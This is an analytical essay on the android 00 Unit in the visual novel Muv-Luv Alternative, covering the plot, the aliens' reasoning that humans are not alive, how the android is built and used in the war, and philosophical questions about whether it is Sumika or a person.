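# The 00 Unit in Muv-Luv Alternative: a human mind rebuilt as a quantum-computer android

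## The game, its adaptations and the world of the story

The 00 Unit is an android in *Muv-Luv Alternative*, a 2006 science-fiction game by the Japanese developer âge. Its brain is a quantum computer that carries the mind of Sumika Kagami, a girl whom alien invaders had reduced to a living brain. The people who rebuilt her need her as a weapon, and she has Sumika's face and grief, so the story raises the question of whether she is still a person and, if so, whether she is the same one.

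*Muv-Luv Alternative* is a visual novel, a game that one mostly reads. Text appears along the bottom of the screen over pictures of the characters, actors voice the lines, and the player clicks through dialogue, narration and the hero's private thoughts. Every so often, the player makes a choice that steers the plot. The first *Muv-Luv* has nineteen possible endings, and a bad enough choice sends the player back to an earlier save. The hero's private thoughts matter for anyone using the story as a thought experiment, because the player sees the android largely through his eyes. He is a young man in love with her, so he is hardly a neutral witness to whether she is really Sumika.

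### Extra, Unlimited and Alternative

The story has three parts across two games. The first game, *Muv-Luv*, came out on 28 February 2003 and contains two of the parts.

*Extra* is a school comedy. Takeru Shirogane, an ordinary student, wakes up to find an heiress, Meiya Mitsurugi, in his bed, just as Sumika, the girl next door, walks in to get him up for school. The two compete for him for the rest of the story, and the player can choose either of them or one of three other classmates. In the original release, the player had to finish both Sumika's and Meiya's storylines to unlock the second part.

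That second part, *Unlimited*, begins in the same bedroom, but nobody comes to wake him. Takeru goes outside and finds his neighbourhood in ruins, with a giant military robot lying across what used to be Sumika's house. He is in another world, where humanity has spent decades fighting aliens called the BETA. His classmates are military cadets here, with the same names and mostly the same personalities, though his best friend from *Extra*, a boy, is a girl in this world. None of them has met him before. He trains with them to pilot the robots, but humanity still loses. Alternative IV, a secret research programme that was supposed to turn the war around, is cancelled. The rival programme, Alternative V, sends several hundred thousand colonists to another planet and leaves everyone else to make a last stand. According to the character notes in Muv-Luv Wiki's *Muv Luv Alternative (Anime)*, Takeru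 fights for three years and dies in battle.

Then he wakes up in the same room, on the same day, and *Alternative* begins. This time he remembers how the war went. He has kept his soldier's body but not his rank, so he has to go through basic training again. According to the fan-written summary on TV Tropes, he goes straight to the head of Alternative IV and trades what he knows of the future for a bigger part in her project.

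The trade works well at first. Takeru remembers that the BETA will land in Japan on 11 November, and his warning puts the defenders on alert, so there are far fewer deaths. But his knowledge becomes less reliable as he uses it. A senior United Nations official visits earlier than in the timeline he remembers. When a BETA later kills his instructor in front of him, he believes he caused the death by changing the timeline.

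### The war up to 2001

The official site of a spin-off anime, *TVアニメ「トータル・イクリプス」*, expands BETA, a clumsy English acronym, as "Beings of the Extra Terrestrial origin which is Adversary of human race". According to the site, humans discovered the BETA on Mars in 1958 and first came into direct contact with them on the Moon in 1967. Honey's Anime's *A Retrospective Reading*, a critic's series about replaying the games, adds that rovers on Mars sent back some blurry photographs before contact with the BETA destroyed them, and that the BETA landed on Earth in 1973 at Kashgar, in western China. By 2001 they held most of Eurasia.

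The alien BETA live in Hives, which are bases dug mostly underground. In 1998 they reached Japan and overran almost half of it, and the island of Sadogashima became the site of the twenty-first Hive. United Nations forces later captured another Hive at Yokohama, and the team that went down into it found preserved human brains. The military then built a base on top of the ruins, and most of *Alternative* takes place in and around it from late October 2001.

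Near the end of the game, Takeru learns that the BETA do not regard humans as alive. The spin-off's official site is therefore wrong, or at least badly misleading, when it describes the BETA as having one unchanging aim, the extermination of the human race, although nearly everyone fighting the war sees it that way.

### Takeru, Sumika, Yuuko and Kasumi

The cast is large, but the story of the 00 Unit needs only four people.

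Takeru Shirogane is the hero, and the player sees the story from his point of view. He is a schoolboy from the peaceful world of *Extra* and has already lived through one defeat by the start of *Alternative*. The world at war had its own Takeru, who is dead.

Sumika Kagami is Takeru's neighbour and childhood friend. Muv-Luv Wiki describes her as "bright, warm and a little bit nosy". She is missing from the world at war, and when Takeru asks about her, he learns there is no record of her.

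Yuuko Kouzuki is one of Takeru's teachers in *Extra*. In the world at war she is a brilliant physicist, the vice-commander of Yokohama Base and the head of Alternative IV. She is also ruthless. In the anime, she admits to Takeru that she deliberately released the BETA that killed his instructor, to test how ready the base was for an attack. She then offers to let him kill her for it, and he refuses.

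Kasumi Yashiro, Yuuko's young assistant, can read minds. She is one of the psychic children that an earlier programme, Alternative III, bred in the hope of communicating with the BETA. When Takeru first gets to know her, her job is to communicate with a living human brain that Yuuko keeps in her laboratory.

That brain is all that remains of Sumika, the only human prisoner to come out of the Yokohama Hive alive. When Yuuko reminds Takeru that no record of his friend exists, she doesn't tell him that the brain is in her lab. He finds out only when she shows him the finished 00 Unit, which has Sumika's face.

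### Parallel worlds and the causality conductor

*Muv-Luv* has countless parallel worlds, including the peaceful world of *Extra* and the world at war. Most of the main characters exist in both, as separate people with the same name and temperament, so there are two Sumikas even before the android is built. Takeru grew up with one of them. The 00 Unit carries the mind of the other, who grew up with a different Takeru and wants revenge on the BETA for his death. Anyone arguing about whether the machine is "really Sumika" therefore has to specify which Sumika they mean.

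Takeru's ability to move between the worlds makes the 00 Unit possible. Yuuko cannot finish the machine because she is stuck on an equation, which her counterpart in the peaceful world has solved. She reasons that Takeru's home world is always pulling him back, and that he could return to it if he wanted to strongly enough. She sets up an experiment to send him there briefly, with Kasumi as his anchor to the world at war. He finds the other Yuuko, who believes his story because his presence confirms her own theory of parallel worlds, and she promises him the formulas in three days. He makes a second trip to collect them. Nobody made these trips in *Unlimited*, which is presumably why Alternative IV failed the first time.

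The consequences become clear on his next visit. After his instructor, Marimo Jinguuji, dies in front of him, Takeru breaks down and flees to the peaceful world, meaning to stay there. The Marimo of that world is alive when he arrives, but a stalker murders her soon afterwards. The other Yuuko, furious, tells him that he is a causality conductor, which means that events in one world can pass through him into the other. He has carried Marimo's death into the peaceful world.

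People also begin to forget Takeru. Meiya agrees to spend a day with him, but the next day she does not know who he is. He tries to push Sumika away to protect her, but she refuses to go. She hears the whole story, believes it and promises not to forget him, and they admit that they love each other. The following day she has forgotten him too. Her diaries show that she had been losing her memories of him for some time and had used her notes to hold on to them. Then the ceiling of the school gym falls on her and leaves her close to death.

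If the accident follows the pattern of Marimo's murder, Sumika has suffered a version of what happened to her counterpart in the world at war, who lost her entire body. The other Yuuko tells Takeru his one hope of undoing the harm he has done in this world is to save the world at war and discover what turned him into a causality conductor. She uses his love for Sumika to guide him back to the right world, which only works if a Sumika is alive there. This is his first solid evidence that she exists in that world. When he returns, the Yuuko of the world at war introduces him to the 00 Unit.

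Takeru has a stake in the 00 Unit that an ordinary soldier would not have. He carried the formulas that made it work, and by the time he meets it, the Sumika he grew up with is badly injured in his original world because he returned there.

### Versions, and where the anime stops

*Muv-Luv Alternative* first went on sale for Windows on 24 February 2006. Like the first game, that version contained sex scenes. âge released an all-ages edition without them on 22 September 2006, and console versions followed from 2011.

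English-speaking players had to wait much longer. Talks over an official translation broke down in the early 2010s, and the translator released the work anyway as an unofficial patch. A 2015 crowdfunding campaign raised more than $1.25 million, five times its target, and the official English version of *Alternative* came out on 18 September 2017. Two English texts are therefore in circulation, and a line quoted online may come from either. The series has now sold more than one million copies worldwide, according to Muv-Luv Portal's *Muv-Luv Series 1 Million Copies Celebration!* (2026). In October, Nelva (2026) reported in *Muv-Luv Prequel Schwarzesmarken Coming to Steam in English* that a forthcoming tactics game would get an add-on with characters from *Alternative*.

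A manga version ran in a monthly magazine from 2007 to 2017 and fills seventeen volumes. The television anime is better known. Fuji TV broadcast its two seasons of twelve episodes each between October 2021 and December 2022. The anime skips *Extra* and *Unlimited* and starts with *Alternative*, so its viewers meet Takeru when he has already lost the war once. They see the school comedy only in flashbacks and on his trips home. The second season, for example, opens with him meeting what the critic Eisenbeis, in *The Fall 2022 Preview Guide*, calls the "rom-com harem anime" versions of his friends.

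The anime also stops well before the end of the game's story. In the Anime News Network forum thread *Muv-Luv Alternative Season 2*, a fan posting as invalidname counted six story arcs in the game and two in each season, which leaves out the last two, a BETA invasion of Yokohama Base and an offensive called Operation Cherry Blossom. The forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but the episode summaries support it. The first season ends with the defeat of a military coup in Japan. The second covers Marimo's death, Takeru's flight and return, the unveiling of the 00 Unit and the assault on the Sadogashima Hive. In its last episode, which no third season has followed, the survivors mourn their dead and learn that their next target is a Hive in Korea, and Takeru, Sumika and Kasumi visit a cherry tree near the base. None of the 24 episode summaries includes either missing arc or the Superior,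 the BETA that commands all the others on Earth and talks with Takeru near the end of the game.

| What the audience learns | Anime (24 episodes) | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Sumika's brain survived and now has an android body | yes | yes |
| She can destroy a Hive with the giant weapon XG-70 | yes | yes |
| She has drawn maps of every Hive on Earth out of the BETA's network | yes | yes |
| The BETA invade Yokohama Base | no | yes |
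| The Superior explains how the BETA regard humans | no | yes |

Someone who has only watched the anime can have an informed opinion on whether the android is Sumika when she wakes up and whether Yuuko had any right to build her. But they have not heard the BETA's side of the war or seen how the 00 Unit's story ends.

### Primary sources and fan summaries

The game is the primary source for what happens in the story. The anime is a primary source only for its own version, which condenses a very long text into 24 episodes. Announcements and websites from the companies behind the series are reliable on dates and releases but less reliable on the plot, because they are promotional and tend to describe the war as the characters understand it at the start. Statements by the series' creator, Kouki Yoshimune, are useful evidence of what he intended.

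Most online accounts of the plot are written by fans. The main examples are TV Tropes and Muv-Luv Wiki, whose front page urges newcomers to play the trilogy before reading the wiki. Much of the description of Takeru's journeys above relies on an episode-by-episode summary of the anime, which is also second-hand. These sources are usually right about who did what and in which order, and there is little reason to doubt them where several agree. They are less reliable for figures, and their estimates of the number of humans still alive in 2001 range from 1 billion to 2.4 billion. They are even less reliable for exact wording, which matters because much of the argument about the BETA depends on the wording of one conversation.

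## Why the aliens do not regard humans as alive

Takeru has that conversation at the end of the game. By then humanity has been trying to communicate with the BETA for more than forty years, through three secret programmes. All it has learned about how they see people is that they do not regard humans as alive.

### Three attempts at contact

Post Apocalyptic Media's *Muv-Luv Alternative Episode 7 Review & Recap* summarises Yuuko's explanation of the earlier programmes to Takeru in the seventh episode of the anime. Alternative I followed the discovery of life on Mars. Zoologists, linguists, mathematicians and cryptographers tried to work out how to talk to it, but failed because they could not even show that the BETA used a language.

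Alternative II began in 1968, the year after the first direct contact on the Moon. Its researchers captured and dissected BETA. The specimens were carbon-based, like all life on Earth, and could cope with any hostile environment. They had no digestive or reproductive system. In hindsight, this strongly suggested that somebody had built them, since an animal that cannot eat or breed has no obvious way to evolve.

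A commenter under the recap asks where the people and metal parts of giant robots that the BETA eat end up, since the BETA have no digestive system. atwiki's *BETA*, a fan-written page, has part of the answer. The soldier-class, the smallest known type of BETA, is made from recycled organic material, including humans the BETA captured or ate.

Alternative III tried telepathy. The Soviet Union found psychics, paired the strongest to produce stronger children, then mass-produced and enhanced the best of these. The telepaths perceived thoughts as images and emotions as colours, and could put the images into words. But they had to be close to a BETA to read it, so the programme sent many into Hives with the assault teams, and most of those died.

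The telepaths found that the BETA think and that they do not count humans as a form of life. The characters treat this finding as settled, though it is hard to see how pictures and colours could convey such a negative belief. The telepaths also tried to send thoughts to the BETA, including a message of peace. The BETA ignored them completely, according to Fables.gg's *Alternative III*, a page on a role-playing site that adds its own inventions to the official material.

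Kasumi came from this programme. According to her Fandom article, she grew in an artificial womb and had exceptional abilities even among her siblings, who feared her. The programme intended to send her into a Hive too, but Alternative IV replaced it first, and Yuuko took her in. Her original name, Trista Shestina, is closer to a serial number, since it combines the Russian for "three hundred" with a surname marking her as one of the sixth generation. In a spin-off, according to the same article, the programme preserved her generation's powers by editing their genes so that their bodies would never develop past their early teens. Alternative III made children to use as instruments and lost most of those it sent out, and its main discovery was that the aliens saw humans as things.

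That discovery explains why the BETA did not answer peace messages, since they did not believe living beings had sent them. It doesn't explain why they thought this way or show whether anyone could change their minds.

### What the Superior tells Takeru

Takeru gets the explanation inside the Original Hive at Kashgar, where the 00 Unit makes it possible for the Superior to speak to him through Sumika and Kasumi. The plot details here come from fan summaries. The atwiki account is the most detailed, but much of it repeats Wikipedia's 2006 article *BETA (Muv-Luv)* almost word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

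According to that account, the BETA were made by the Creators, who are silicon-based. The Superior regards only silicon-based beings as alive, and it tells Takeru that carbon-based life cannot occur naturally. It therefore sees humans as resources to recycle. It does not consider the BETA alive either, itself included, because they are artificial. It calls the ordinary BETA "existences" and itself a "superior existence" rather than living beings.

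According to TV Tropes, the Creators assumed that carbon was too reactive to produce sentient life naturally, and they built that assumption into the BETA. Silicon is a common choice for alien biology in science fiction. TV Tropes' *Silicon-Based Life* explains that it is in the same family of elements as carbon and can also form four bonds, so it could in principle make a great variety of complex structures.

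Fan accounts differ on the purpose of the BETA. TV Tropes describes them as organic mining machines, while atwiki calls them biological weapons. Mining fits the rest of the plot better, because the Superior reveals that large Hives launch resources out of the solar system. People on Earth had seen the launched objects but could not identify them for years.

The Superior also tells Takeru how many BETA there are in the universe. Both atwiki and the old Wikipedia article print the number as "1037", which is almost certainly 10^37 with the formatting lost. TV Tropes gives it as 10^37 and writes out all the zeros. A literal 1,037 would be far too low, since there must be many more BETA than that on Earth alone.

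The figure of 10^37 could count either individual BETA or Superiors. According to atwiki, the Superior seems to mean individual BETA, but Takeru takes it to mean Superiors. TV Tropes takes it to mean individual BETA. If one Superior runs each occupied planet, 10^37 of them would need about ten trillion planets for every star in the observable universe, even on a generous estimate of 10^24 stars. Individual BETA is therefore the more sensible reading, although the game's writer may have chosen the number to frighten players without doing this calculation. Either way, the Superior on Earth runs only a small, local part of an enormous operation.

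### Where the argument fails

The Superior's position can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises:

1. Only something that arose naturally can be alive.
2. Carbon-based life cannot arise naturally.
3. Humans are carbon-based.
4. Anything that is not alive is material to be used.

The first three premises imply that humans are not alive, and together with the fourth they imply that humans are material. None of the summaries states premise 1 outright, but the Superior must assume something like it, because it reasons that the BETA are not alive partly because they were made artificially.

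The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is plainly false, because carbon-based life arose naturally on Earth and humans are descended from it. The Creators seem to have concluded that their own kind of life was the only kind possible because it was the only kind they knew about.

Beings made of a different material need not make this mistake. Centauri Dreams' *Attack of the Carbon Units* (2022) is written as a report by non-human explorers who find carbon-based cells. The explorers get premise 2 right because they look for signs that somebody made the cells. They find none and conclude that cells seem to appear spontaneously wherever the conditions are right.

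The Superior never checks, and nothing humans do could make it reconsider. Talking, reasoning or fighting back would not prove to it that Takeru is alive, because it can do all of these things and does not count itself as alive. Evidence about origins, such as fossils or the ancestry that humans share with bacteria, would be more relevant. But if carbon-based life cannot arise naturally, then some unknown maker must have created the bacteria too, along with any other carbon-based organism he could point to.

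The BETA learn what humans can do, but their belief that humans are not alive stays fixed because the Creators programmed it in. According to Fables.gg's *BETA Obscure Strains*, they produced a new type of BETA to counter the XG-70 within a week of its first successful attack on a Hive. TV Tropes also describes them adapting rapidly to human tactics.

### Applying the test to four cases

The Superior's test might be purely about chemistry, so that anything silicon-based is alive, or it might also require a natural origin, as in premise 1. The difference doesn't matter for most of the characters.

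| | Chemistry alone | Chemistry and natural origin |
|---|---|---|
| A human | not alive | not alive |
| A BETA | not alive | not alive |
| A Creator | alive | alive, if the Creators arose naturally |
| The 00 Unit | alive only if it counts as silicon-based | not alive, because humans built it |

The choice between the two readings matters only for the 00 Unit. If chemistry is all that counts, a machine with the right components could be alive even though the girl whose mind it carries was not. The second reading, in which origin matters, fits the Superior's words better, since the Superior would have little reason to mention whether carbon-based life occurs *naturally* if origin were irrelevant. On that reading, the android is in the same position as the BETA because both were made for a purpose.

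Kasumi would fail both tests because she is carbon-based and was made in a laboratory. Yet almost any human reader would say she is alive, and how a living thing came into existence doesn't determine whether it is alive now, so premise 1 is doubtful too.

### Life, intelligence and moral importance

The Superior's argument conflates being alive, being intelligent, and mattering morally. A bacterium is alive without being intelligent, and the Superior says it is not alive itself, although it commands armies and can hold a conversation.

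Fan summaries sometimes blur these questions too. On TV Tropes, the Creators rule out carbon-based sentient life in one place and all carbon-based life in another. The broader version fits the plot better. The BETA are carbon-based themselves, and the telepaths found that they think, so the Superior would be an obvious counterexample to a rule against carbon-based minds. The Superior can accept that it thinks and still deny that it is alive, which is consistent with a rule against all carbon-based life.

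This also means Takeru would gain nothing by convincing the Superior that humans are intelligent. It could agree and carry on mining, because in its view moral importance depends entirely on being alive, and humans are not alive.

That step, premise 4, would be a bad premise even if the other three were true. People treat gravel and most other lifeless things as material, plausibly because nothing can go well or badly for them. But a human prisoner in a Hive can be in pain and afraid, whether or not she counts as alive under the Creators' definition. Someone could accept the Superior's whole theory of life and still think that what the BETA do to people is terrible.

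### Aliens who overlook human intelligence

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) discuss a milder version of the same problem in their paper *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*. They consider aliens who are more intelligent than humans and cannot tell that humans are intelligent.

Szocik and Abylkasymova see no reason to believe the common assumption that a superior mind would contain something like the human mind as an earlier stage, and would therefore recognise it. They compare the aliens' view of humans to the human view of fish, which might be intelligent by some measure that nobody has thought to use. They also suggest that human intelligence evolved to make up for a body with few natural weapons or defences. Aliens who solved the same problems with different adaptations might not class what humans do as intelligence. In that case, they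 would not recognise even mathematics and art as the work of intelligent beings, and a team like Alternative I could not get their attention.

Szocik and Abylkasymova think humanity would, on the whole, be better off unrecognised. Their main reason comes from a theory in which every civilisation tries to destroy the others before they can destroy it. Under that theory, aliens who don't notice a rival have no motive to strike first. They might even protect humans as a form of life, much as space agencies try not to contaminate other planets. The danger is that indifferent aliens might kill people when landing a spacecraft, as carelessly as a person walking down a road steps on insects.

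The BETA contradict two assumptions behind this optimism. The first is that such aliens would find nothing attractive on Earth. The BETA want its resources and count human bodies among them, so the deaths are not accidents like those of the insects. The second is that the aliens would see humans as living things. Szocik and Abylkasymova call the alternative "as interesting as it is extremely unrealistic", but they concede in a footnote that aliens with a different chemistry might not count carbon-based organisms as life under their own definition. The BETA hold almost exactly this position, so humans lose any protection they might have had for being alive.

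The paper's advice is that humanity should try not to be recognised even as a living form, because some aliens might destroy all life they find in case it later becomes a threat. That would be sensible against those aliens but disastrous against the BETA, which are miners and could mine an organism they mistook for a mineral deposit.

The other big difference is that the BETA are tools. The aliens in the thought experiment misjudge humans because of how their own minds evolved, whereas the BETA apply a definition that the Creators gave them. Nothing in the fan accounts suggests that the Creators have ever examined a human, and they might correct the mistake at once if they did. But they may be hard to reach. The role-playing site Fables.gg, a weak source, has the Superior saying that it is not in direct contact with the Creators, and speculates that they may be extinct.

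In the manga's final chapter, set in 2049, humanity has cleared the BETA from Earth and is sending an expedition to the Creators' home planet. According to TV Tropes, the expedition's mission is to get the Creators to recognise humans as alive, by force if diplomacy fails.

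## How the 00 Unit is made and used in the story

Alternative III produced telepaths who could read the BETA but never got a reply. Alternative IV aims to build the 00 Unit, a thinking machine with no living body. It could read the BETA as the telepaths had, and might get a reply because it would not be human. Players usually explain the two zeros as zero vital signs and zero biological basis.

Yuuko gives Takeru a vaguer version in the third episode of the anime. According to Post Apocalyptic Media's recap, she describes a plan in which "a single child" brings new hope to mankind, and says that Kasumi and the brain in the cylinder are two parts of a set. By the seventh episode, Post Apocalyptic Media's "darkest theory" was that the brain was Sumika's.

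### The deadline and the missing idea

Yuuko has to finish the 00 Unit before her political rivals shut down her project, Alternative IV. The supporters of Alternative V want to evacuate a small part of humanity and bombard the Hives with G-bombs, which are more powerful than nuclear weapons and use an element found only in Hives. In the timeline Takeru remembers from *Unlimited*, they prevailed at Christmas 2001. He wakes up on 22 October, so Alternative IV has about two months. According to Muv-Luv Wiki's *Kouzuki Yuuko*, she has been inventing threats to scare off the other faction. Takeru is a causality conductor, and through him she also receives memories of the earlier defeat, which make her more ruthless.

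The project grew out of a paper on "quantum causality theory" that Yuuko wrote at seventeen. She was running Alternative IV by 1995, but got stuck a few months before Takeru arrived. In *Unlimited*, after Alternative IV is cancelled, she gets drunk and complains to him that she could not fit "15 billion semiconductors in the palm of a hand".

If Yuuko means transistors, the number no longer sounds impossible. A desktop processor in 2001 had tens of millions, and phone chips reached about 15 billion around 2021. But she could not wait twenty years, and better manufacturing might not have made her design work, because it also relied on a theory that contained a mistake.

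According to TV Tropes' *Muv-Luv Alternative*, Yuuko's counterpart in the peaceful world found the mistake thanks to a role-playing video game. The world at war never developed game consoles, so its Yuuko never had the same idea, which is partly why humanity lost the war in *Unlimited*. In *Alternative*, she learns that her theory is wrong only when Takeru tells her that the other Yuuko said so.

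Takeru then makes the trips to fetch the corrected formulas. Kasumi has to keep him in mind the whole time he is away, or everyone in the world at war will forget him and he will have no safe way back. Muv-Luv Wiki's *Yashiro Kasumi* describes her sketching him over and over, sometimes for days. The formulas let Yuuko build her quantum computer, although it remains unclear how equations shrink the hardware.

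### Where the mind comes from

The BETA held Sumika prisoner in the Yokohama Hive with the Takeru of her world, who died trying to protect her. What the BETA did to her left her deeply traumatised, and only her brain was left when United Nations forces took the Hive in 1999.

They had used G-bombs in the attack. According to Fables.gg's *Alternative IV*, the explosions disabled most of the pods where the BETA kept their prisoners' brains, and by the time the military had finished building Yokohama Base, only Sumika's brain was still alive. Fables.gg's *BETA Hives* adds that the Hive's reactor powers the pods. The site is a weak source, but this detail fits the rest of the plot. If it is right, the humans kept the reactor running under their headquarters for two years.

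For a long time, Kasumi could read only images with no clear meaning from the brain, which she called "halations". Eventually she made out a name, Kagami Sumika, and she and Sumika became friends.

Yuuko had little choice of candidate because no other brain had survived, but Sumika also had two advantages. According to Fables.gg, the BETA had already connected her brain to the Hives' communication network. She was also extraordinarily lucky, which in Yuuko's theory means that she unconsciously picked the course of action with the best outcome. The United Nations screens its pilots for this ability, and the strongest join the squadron that will guard the 00 Unit. According to TV Tropes, Sumika's ability is stronger than any of theirs.

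### Moving, copying or reading out

Sumika's brain dies when Yuuko makes the unit because, according to Muv-Luv Wiki's *Kagami Sumika*, humans don't have the technology to keep it alive outside the BETA's cylinder. Yuuko tells Takeru that the death was unavoidable. He is shocked, but accepts that it may have been a mercy, because nobody could know what she was experiencing in the cylinder.

Fan accounts of the transfer differ. In episode summaries of the anime, Yuuko transplants Sumika's personality into a new body. According to Muv-Luv Wiki, she uses a replica of Sumika's body and the recovered brain, which could suggest that the brain itself is inside the android. That can't be right if the brain died and the android thinks with a quantum computer. In *Strike Frontier*, a later spin-off game, a dying Yuuko has her daughter transfer her consciousness to a spare 00 Unit, so the series seems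 to describe the process mainly as moving a mind.

A mind in living tissue can only get into a computer if somebody reads it out and rebuilds it there, so "transplant" describes the result Yuuko wants better than it describes the procedure. Most plausibly, the machine receives a read-out of Sumika's mind and the original dies in the process.

According to the wiki, removing the brain from the cylinder kills it. The wiki does not suggest that the read-out itself would have done so. With better life support, Yuuko might have ended up with a living brain and a working android, both with Sumika's memories.

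### Why the unit doesn't work at first

The finished unit is useless, but Yuuko thinks Takeru can repair it because memories pass between worlds through him. When he flees to the peaceful world after his instructor's death, she lets him go and tells him he has served his purpose. This is misleading at best, since according to Muv-Luv Wiki she let him leave so early mainly to get data from the other Sumika into the 00 Unit. She had also left her counterpart instructions for sending him back.

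The Sumika of the peaceful world was losing her memories of Takeru, and these were presumably part of what the android received. If so, Yuuko repaired one Sumika by taking memories from another, who did not know about the war until Takeru told her.

The extra memories aren't enough. When Takeru returns, the android keeps breaking down and swearing to kill every BETA in revenge for the Takeru she lost. Yuuko has him spend time with her between training sessions, and Kasumi helps with what the staff call "tuning". Within days Sumika is stable. She also recovers her habit of punching Takeru when he annoys her, a running joke in *Extra*. TV Tropes notes that his military training doesn't stop her from flooring him. Yuuko decides Sumika is ready for a combat assessment and schedules it for a real battle.

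### The XG-70 and the attack on Sadogashima

Sumika has to control the XG-70, or Susanoo, a flying fortress more than 130 metres long from an abandoned American project. It carries a particle cannon, and a force field protects it from the lasers that make ordinary aircraft useless against the BETA. The Americans could not control the field, and without a 00 Unit on board, the machine liquefies its pilots. According to Fables.gg, the 00 Unit's computing power was the proposed solution, and Yuuko's side had one of the two remaining prototypes modified so that only the 00 Unit could operate it.

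Yuuko gets both prototypes in exchange for XM3, an operating system for the giant robots that she based on Takeru's video-game habits. Muv-Luv Wiki reports that the formal trials of XM3 did not impress the Americans, but that they changed their minds after live BETA got loose and they saw how pilots using it fought. This must be the outbreak that Yuuko caused, in which BETA killed Takeru's instructor, so causing it helped her get the XG-70.

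The attack on the Sadogashima Hive ends on Christmas Day 2001, around the time the United Nations cancelled Alternative IV in *Unlimited*. Sumika fires the cannon twice. Mecha Alliance's *Episode Review* describes the shots blowing away the Hive's monument (the tower above the underground part) and killing thousands of BETA. Nobody had damaged a Hive without G-bombs before.

Then Sumika passes out and the XG-70 crashes. Takeru carries her off the island while the squadron's captain, Michiru Isumi, stays behind to blow up the machine before the BETA can capture it. Her explosion destroys the entire island and kills the many BETA still alive underground, though some summaries credit the two earlier shots with destroying the Hive. It also causes a tsunami that wrecks much of Japan's coast. The attackers lose more than half of their force.

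Yuuko blames Sumika's fainting on jealousy. Sumika was afraid that Takeru would leave her for Meiya, and this fear made her level of ODL, a fluid her artificial brain depends on, drop too low. Yuuko had repaired the unit by using Takeru's love to stabilise Sumika, so the weapon can fail whenever Sumika doubts that love.

### How the BETA learn from the unit

During the battle, Sumika also got into the BETA's network and brought back maps of every Hive on Earth, the best intelligence of the war. Yuuko can use them to plan further attacks.

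The 00 Unit also leaked information to the BETA. At Sadogashima, the BETA already seemed to know the humans' plans and moved to cut off Takeru's escape. TV Tropes explains that they had been secretly reading Sumika's mind. Until then they had relied on overwhelming numbers and had never needed tactics, but the 00 Unit unintentionally taught them human ones.

The leak almost certainly happens through the ODL, a coolant that the staff have to purify regularly at the reactor under Yokohama Base. Hive reactors are a strain of BETA, as the old Wikipedia article notes, so routine maintenance puts Sumika in contact with the enemy. Building the base there had seemed sensible when the reactor was only captured equipment that kept her brain alive.

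According to Muv-Luv Wiki, the BETA had deliberately left the Yokohama Hive behind to study humans. Sumika realises this first and tells Mitsuki Hayase, who took over the squadron after Isumi's death. Yuuko is the third to understand, and she breaks down laughing in front of her staff.

By then the BETA are attacking the base, using what they have learned. The defenders drive them off, but more than half of the staff are killed or wounded, and the base loses nearly all its robots and about two thirds of its capacity. Hayase dies setting off two explosive charges to destroy the reactor. That closes the leak, but if the coolant explanation is right, it also removes the only place where Sumika's ODL can be purified, and she cannot last long without it.

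### The final operation and Sumika's end

TV Tropes gives an estimate of less than 19 days before the BETA can counter both the XG-70 and G-bombs, and a new type of laser BETA has already appeared at a Hive in Siberia. The leak has also strengthened the case for Alternative V, because its supporters can argue for using the G-bombs at once, before they become obsolete, without waiting to evacuate anyone.

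Yuuko's side persuades the world to attack the Original Hive first, in Operation Cherry Blossom. The target is the Superior, which according to atwiki is the Hive's reactor. Forces around the world attack the outermost Hives as a diversion, while the second XG-70, barely finished, drops from orbit with Takeru, Sumika and Kasumi on board. On the way down, shuttle pilots shield it from enemy fire with their craft.

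Sumika had tried to keep Takeru out of the mission by mocking his love for her. It almost worked, until Meiya told him that Sumika had been crying afterwards. A machine that only carried out Yuuko's plan would have had no reason to keep him away, since the plan needed Takeru at the controls.

Takeru's five former classmates die inside the Hive or on the way to the Superior. Meiya, the last to die, holds off the BETA long enough for the XG-70 to fire, then begs Takeru to shoot even though the blast will kill her. He does, and the blast destroys the Superior.

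Sumika dies soon afterwards, probably because nobody has been able to purify her coolant since the battle at Yokohama. Kasumi then tells Takeru that Sumika's longing to see him again, combined with the after-effects of the G-bombs at Yokohama, had pulled him out of his own world and sent him back to 22 October every time he died. The loop continued after her brain died and ended only when the android did, so whatever held Takeru there had survived the transfer. He returns to a rebuilt version of his old world, and in the world at war only Kasumi and Yuuko remember him.

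### Gains and costs

TV Tropes and Muv-Luv Wiki both say the unit ultimately gained humanity about thirty more years, though neither explains where the estimate comes from. It may be too low, since humanity eventually clears the Earth of BETA in the manga's ending. But the losses at Yokohama and the rush to attack the Original Hive both resulted from the leak, so they should be counted against the unit itself. Yuuko may have suffered for them too. Muv-Luv Wiki describes a recording of her under interrogation, presumably as a prisoner, telling a disbelieving audience that a bratty hero had saved their world.

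| Stage | Gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making and restoring the unit | a mind that can enter the BETA's network and control the XG-70 | the life of Sumika's brain; the other Sumika's memories of Takeru |
| Sadogashima | one Hive destroyed; maps of all the others | more than half of the attacking force; Isumi; the first XG-70; the island |
| The leak and the attack on Yokohama | the reactor destroyed and the leak closed | human tactics in the BETA's hands; more than half of the base's staff killed or wounded; Hayase |
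| Operation Cherry Blossom | the Superior destroyed; an estimated 30 years | Sumika; Takeru's five classmates; the second XG-70; most of the orbital assault troops |

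## Whether the 00 Unit is Sumika, and whether using her was justified

Sumika's brain dies when Yuuko makes the 00 Unit, and the android dies after the final battle. If the android is Sumika, she survived the loss of her brain and died only then. If not, Yuuko killed a prisoner and sent someone else into battle with Sumika's face and memories. Whether the android is a person is a separate question, because she could be a person without being Sumika, just as Meiya is.

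Philosophers have written a lot about cases like this, but there is no sign that the game's creator, Kouki Yoshimune, drew on their work. He traces the trilogy's structure to the video game *Dragon Quest III* in The Games Cabin's *Muv-Luv Author Kouki Yoshimune, Mafia Kajita, and BRZRK discussion*, a fan translation of a 2016 interview. The philosophers' theories can help us think about the story, but they are not evidence of what he meant by it.

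### Is the android a person?

In the 1690s, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. The android easily meets this definition. She remembers the Hive as something that happened to her, and she wants revenge for it. When she tries to keep Takeru out of the last mission, she has to predict his feelings and act against her own wishes.

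David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that a machine with the same organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious too. This is a reply to sceptics who think a machine might do all this without feeling anything. If a surgeon replaced someone's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, the patient's behaviour would not change. If the patient ended up with no consciousness, it must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while the patient sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

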